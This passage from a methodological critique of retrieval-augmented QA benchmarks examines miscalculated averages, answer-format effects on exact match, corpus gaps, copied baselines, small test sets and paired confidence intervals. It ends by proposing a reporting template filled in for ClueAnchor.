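Recalculating the averages reveals other errors. The ten question-alone scores for Qwen average 31.47, but the paper prints 31.27 and reports no other value that would show which number is wrong. In PyRAG's table of trained methods, Shi and colleagues give plain RAG an average of 21.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. That average covers only three test sets and omits MuSiQue, which the other rows include. Adding it lowers the average to 17.1%, so the error makes PyRAG's gain over plain RAG look about four points too small.

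Readers can also check whether scores fit the stated number of questions. If each answer scores 0 or 1, a percentage from *n* questions must be a multiple of 100/*n*, apart from rounding. ClueAnchor's table includes REPLUG, an earlier method that gives retrieved passages to an unmodified model. Chen and colleagues list at least 2,032 questions for every test set, but 19 of REPLUG's 20 scores fit a sample of 600. Only one in five of the scores possible with 3,000 questions would fit that pattern, so Chen and colleagues probably tested REPLUG on a smaller sample. Its margin of error on each set would then be about four points instead of two.

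### Splitting the ablation by group

Averages over all ten sets can also hide differences between in-domain and out-of-domain effects. The next table shows how much accuracy ClueAnchor loses on each group when it is trained without one of its reasoning paths.

| Path removed | Llama, in-domain | Llama, out-of-domain | Qwen, in-domain | Qwen, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 6.70 | 8.54 | 2.97 | 1.19 |
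| External | 7.37 | 9.65 | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Anchored | 0.29 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Anchored reasoning helps more out of domain with Llama but more in domain with Qwen. The same is true of the internal path. Only the external path matters more out of domain for both models.

The anchored path's effects are also small enough for chance to matter. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the in-domain and out-of-domain effects is about 0.74 points if the two versions of a model disagree on 10% of questions, and about 1.05 points if they disagree on 20%. The difference is 0.87 points for Llama and 0.42 points in the other direction for Qwen. These margins don't include variation between training runs, so the results don't establish a stable pattern.

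### Learned answer formats

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it to answer in the format that the scoring script accepts. That skill carries over to any dataset with short answers, so the higher scores can look like generalization.

*InstructReplay* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can strongly affect answer format. After fine-tuning on 9,600 short question-answer pairs, three instruction-tuned models gave much shorter answers, and their scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer. Their scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the options, changed by no more than three points. The models had kept most of their knowledge but changed how they answered. Although shorter answers lowered scores on the four written-answer benchmarks, they would help under exact match.

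The choice of score can even reverse a ranking. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DualRAG*, compared several systems that search repeatedly while answering. They used exact match, a looser accuracy measure that checks for the key content of the reference answer, and a language-model judge. These are three of their results on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

| System | Exact match | Looser accuracy | Language-model judge |
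|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRAG | 53.4% | 58.8% | 74.3% |
| IRCoT | 52.5% | 69.7% | 79.4% |
| DualRAG | 49.7% | 70.0% | 79.7% |

MetaRAG is first on exact match and last on the other two measures. Its answers are probably shorter, since its score is only 5 points higher on the looser measure, while DualRAG's is 20 points higher.

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DualRAG. On MuSiQue, exact match rose by 2.8 points and the looser accuracy measure by only 0.3, which suggests the model learned to give shorter answers. But the judge's score rose by 2.3 points, and on 2WikiMultihopQA all three measures rose by at least six points, so shorter answers probably don't explain the whole improvement.

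A badly formatted baseline makes every other method look better. *CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) reports 12.6% exact match on HotpotQA for plain RAG with Qwen3-8B, and 52.2% for Self-Certainty, which samples several answers from the same model and keeps the most confident one. Choosing between samples is unlikely to have quadrupled the model's accuracy, because the same method gained only two points on TriviaQA and lost three on MuSiQue. Plain RAG's answers probably failed to match the reference answers because of wording or prompting.

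Chen and colleagues call their measure "accuracy" without defining it, so it is unclear how much answer format affects ClueAnchor's gains. Reporting both exact match and containment would help clarify this. A better control would be to train the same model on short answers to the same questions, without ClueAnchor's reasoning paths, as a second baseline. RA-DIT is the closest existing comparison because it trains the model to answer directly. It gets about 40% of ClueAnchor's in-domain gain and half of its out-of-domain gain.

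### Different retrievers, corpora and prompts

Plain RAG scores can serve as a common baseline only within a single paper. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary retrieval on HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues report 49.8%, Shi and colleagues 30.3%, and Sun and colleagues 16.5%. This 33-point range is three times ClueAnchor's gain on that dataset. The papers use different retrievers and document collections, but those differences can't explain the whole range. Sun and colleagues searched only the passages that came with 1,000 sampled questions, which should have made the evidence easier to find, yet their score is the lowest.

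The document collection can also change which method looks best. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the supporting documents annotated in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. It was missing 295,331 of them, so it lacked necessary evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

These gaps affect training as well as testing. While training a search agent with the Search-R1 method, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, probably from memory. The training rewarded those answers as if the search had worked.

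Adding the missing documents before training raised exact match by two to six points under the same test conditions, more than the differences between the four training methods. Search-R1 ranked third when training and testing both used the original corpus, but first when both used the repaired one. When all four methods were retrained using only questions answerable from both versions of the corpus, the choice of training corpus made a difference of at most about one point. This is good evidence that the missing documents caused the earlier difference.

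The format of the search commands also affected scores. With the format that Qwen3-8B learned in its original training, Search-R1 scored 49.5% and GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual search steps, scored 47.2%. With a different format, Search-R1 fell to 42.4% and GiGPO to 45.4%.

The size of the collection can change which method performs best. Levy and colleagues compared complete RAG pipelines and found that one ranked relevant documents best in collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents, while another did so in collections of 25,000 to 200,000. A result on a small test corpus may therefore not hold for a large one.

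### Copied baselines

Authors often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the systems again. This saves computing time, but the copied scores depend on the original paper's retriever, prompts and test questions, and they carry over any errors in the original evaluation.

Shi and colleagues report that Search-R1 scores 37.0% on HotpotQA, 41.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 14.6% on MuSiQue and 36.8% on Bamboogle. *ReSeek* (2025) reports the same four scores. Separate runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the two tables almost certainly repeat one measurement and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

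Copying can also introduce errors. For a 3-billion-parameter version of the search agent Search-o1, *ReSeek* and *RE-Searcher* (2025) report the same scores on six datasets but different ones on Bamboogle: 1.9% in *ReSeek* and 32.0% in *RE-Searcher*. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so 32.0% is exactly 40 correct answers, while no whole number of correct answers gives 1.9%. The 1.9% figure is probably a mistake. It lowers Search-o1's average in *ReSeek* from 22.4% to 18.7%, which makes every method compared with that average look better than it should.

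In the PRISMA paper, Liu and colleagues mark the scores they copied, which makes their comparisons easier to judge. They report that PRISMA beats TIRESRAG-R1, the strongest trained competitor on MuSiQue, by 11.2 points. But PRISMA uses Qwen3-4B, while TIRESRAG-R1's copied score comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under another paper's settings. The lead therefore reflects differences in the model and search setup as well as the method.

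Rerunning a baseline is better but often requires guesswork. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to reproduce MetaRAG, which checks its own answers and searches again when they look doubtful. The original baseline prompts and sample of 500 test questions weren't public, the original paper didn't fully explain how it combined two retrievers, and OpenAI had updated the underlying model. They confirmed that MetaRAG beats standard RAG, but got lower scores than the original paper reported. Different test questions could explain some of that drop, since two random samples of 500 can easily give scores six points apart.

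### Subsets and small test sets

Papers can use the same dataset name for different sets of questions. The full PopQA has 14,267 questions, but Sun and colleagues use a subset of 1,399 about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. The CRAG paper also uses 1,399 PopQA questions. Chen and colleagues sample 3,000, so most of theirs must come from outside the subset, and a random sample would include only about 290 of these obscure questions. Models can answer fewer of the obscure questions from memory, so retrieval can help more. A gain on the subset is therefore not comparable with a gain on the full dataset.

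Bamboogle has the opposite problem. Everyone uses the same 125 questions, but that is too few, so a score of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. Shi and colleagues report 46.1% for the trained version of PyRAG and 42.4% for ReSearch, a difference of fewer than five questions.

That difference decides which method has the higher average. Over four test sets, PyRAG averages 39.2% and ReSearch 38.9%. Without Bamboogle, ReSearch leads 37.8% to 36.9%. Because the average weights each test set equally, a Bamboogle question counts many times as much as a question from a larger set, so a few lucky answers can change the ranking.

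Zhao and colleagues avoid this by weighting every question equally, which gives Bamboogle only 3% of the total weight. With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 then leads GiGPO by 2.26 points. If each dataset counted equally, the lead would be 0.99 points, because GiGPO did better on Bamboogle. Both averages are valid, but a paper needs to state which one it uses and give the score for each dataset. ClueAnchor's test sets are similar in size, so its overall gain over plain RAG is about 11.7 points with either average.

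### Paired intervals

On a single test set, the margin for a paired comparison depends on two counts. Suppose the new method corrects *b* of the baseline's wrong answers and spoils *c* of its right ones, out of *n* questions. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are:

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

PRISMA's error-checking agent can trigger another search or a second attempt at the answer. Liu and colleagues report that, on 500 MuSiQue questions, it corrected 13 answers and made two correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 28.4% to 30.6%. The paired 95% interval for this gain is 0.7 to 3.7 points. Without these counts, a reader would have to treat the two percentages as independent and would get an interval from about −3 to +8 points, too wide to show any improvement.

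*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar gain, measured on many more questions. Letting a model read up to two extra paragraphs corrected 211 of 6,000 answers and made 83 correct answers wrong. Exact match rose by 2.1 points, with a paired interval of 1.6 to 2.7. The paper also gives an interval for the gain in F1, which was 2.39 points (1.87 to 2.90). Because F1 allows partial credit, the researchers calculated this interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions and measures how much the gain varies.

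A comparison needs to account for variation between runs as well as the choice of questions, but paired intervals cover only the choice of questions. Sun and colleagues ran CQC-RAG with five random seeds because it rewrites each question in several random ways. Its exact match on PopQA averaged 46.86% with a standard deviation of 0.28, while its closest competitor scored 46.46%. The 0.40-point lead is larger than the standard deviation but amounts to about six of the 1,399 questions. If the two systems disagreed on 10% of the questions, the paired interval's margin of error would be about 1.7 points, which is larger than the lead.

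### A reporting template

A useful report gives the following for every test set:

- The exact subset, the number of questions and their relation to each method's training data.
- The untrained model's scores with the question alone and with plain RAG.
- The trained model's scores with the question alone, retrieved passages and gold passages.
- The gain over plain RAG, the numbers of answers gained and lost, and a paired interval.
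- Exact match and containment scores, with a judge's score if answers are long.

The report should also state the corpus, retriever, number of passages, prompts and number of training runs, and mark any scores copied from other work. It should present averages last and state how they are weighted.

Here is part of the template filled in for ClueAnchor with Llama.

| Test set and size | Relation to training data | Untrained, question alone | Untrained, plain RAG | ClueAnchor, question alone | ClueAnchor, retrieved passages | Gain over plain RAG |
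|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 3,000 | Same dataset | 32.97 | 49.80 | not reported | 61.03 | 11.23 ± 2.5 |
| BeerQA, 3,000 | Nearly all from training datasets | 26.40 | 46.63 | not reported | 56.20 | 9.57 ± 2.5 |
| PopQA, 3,000 | Similar templates, different facts | 25.90 | 48.93 | not reported | 62.60 | 13.67 ± 2.5 |
| MuSiQue, 2,417 | Some shared single steps | 8.54 | 15.08 | not reported | 24.67 | 9.59 ± 2.2 |

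The margins treat the two systems' scores as independent, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers ClueAnchor gained and lost. Paired margins would probably be narrower. The lack of question-alone scores matters more, because they would show how much of each gain remains when ClueAnchor has no passages to read.
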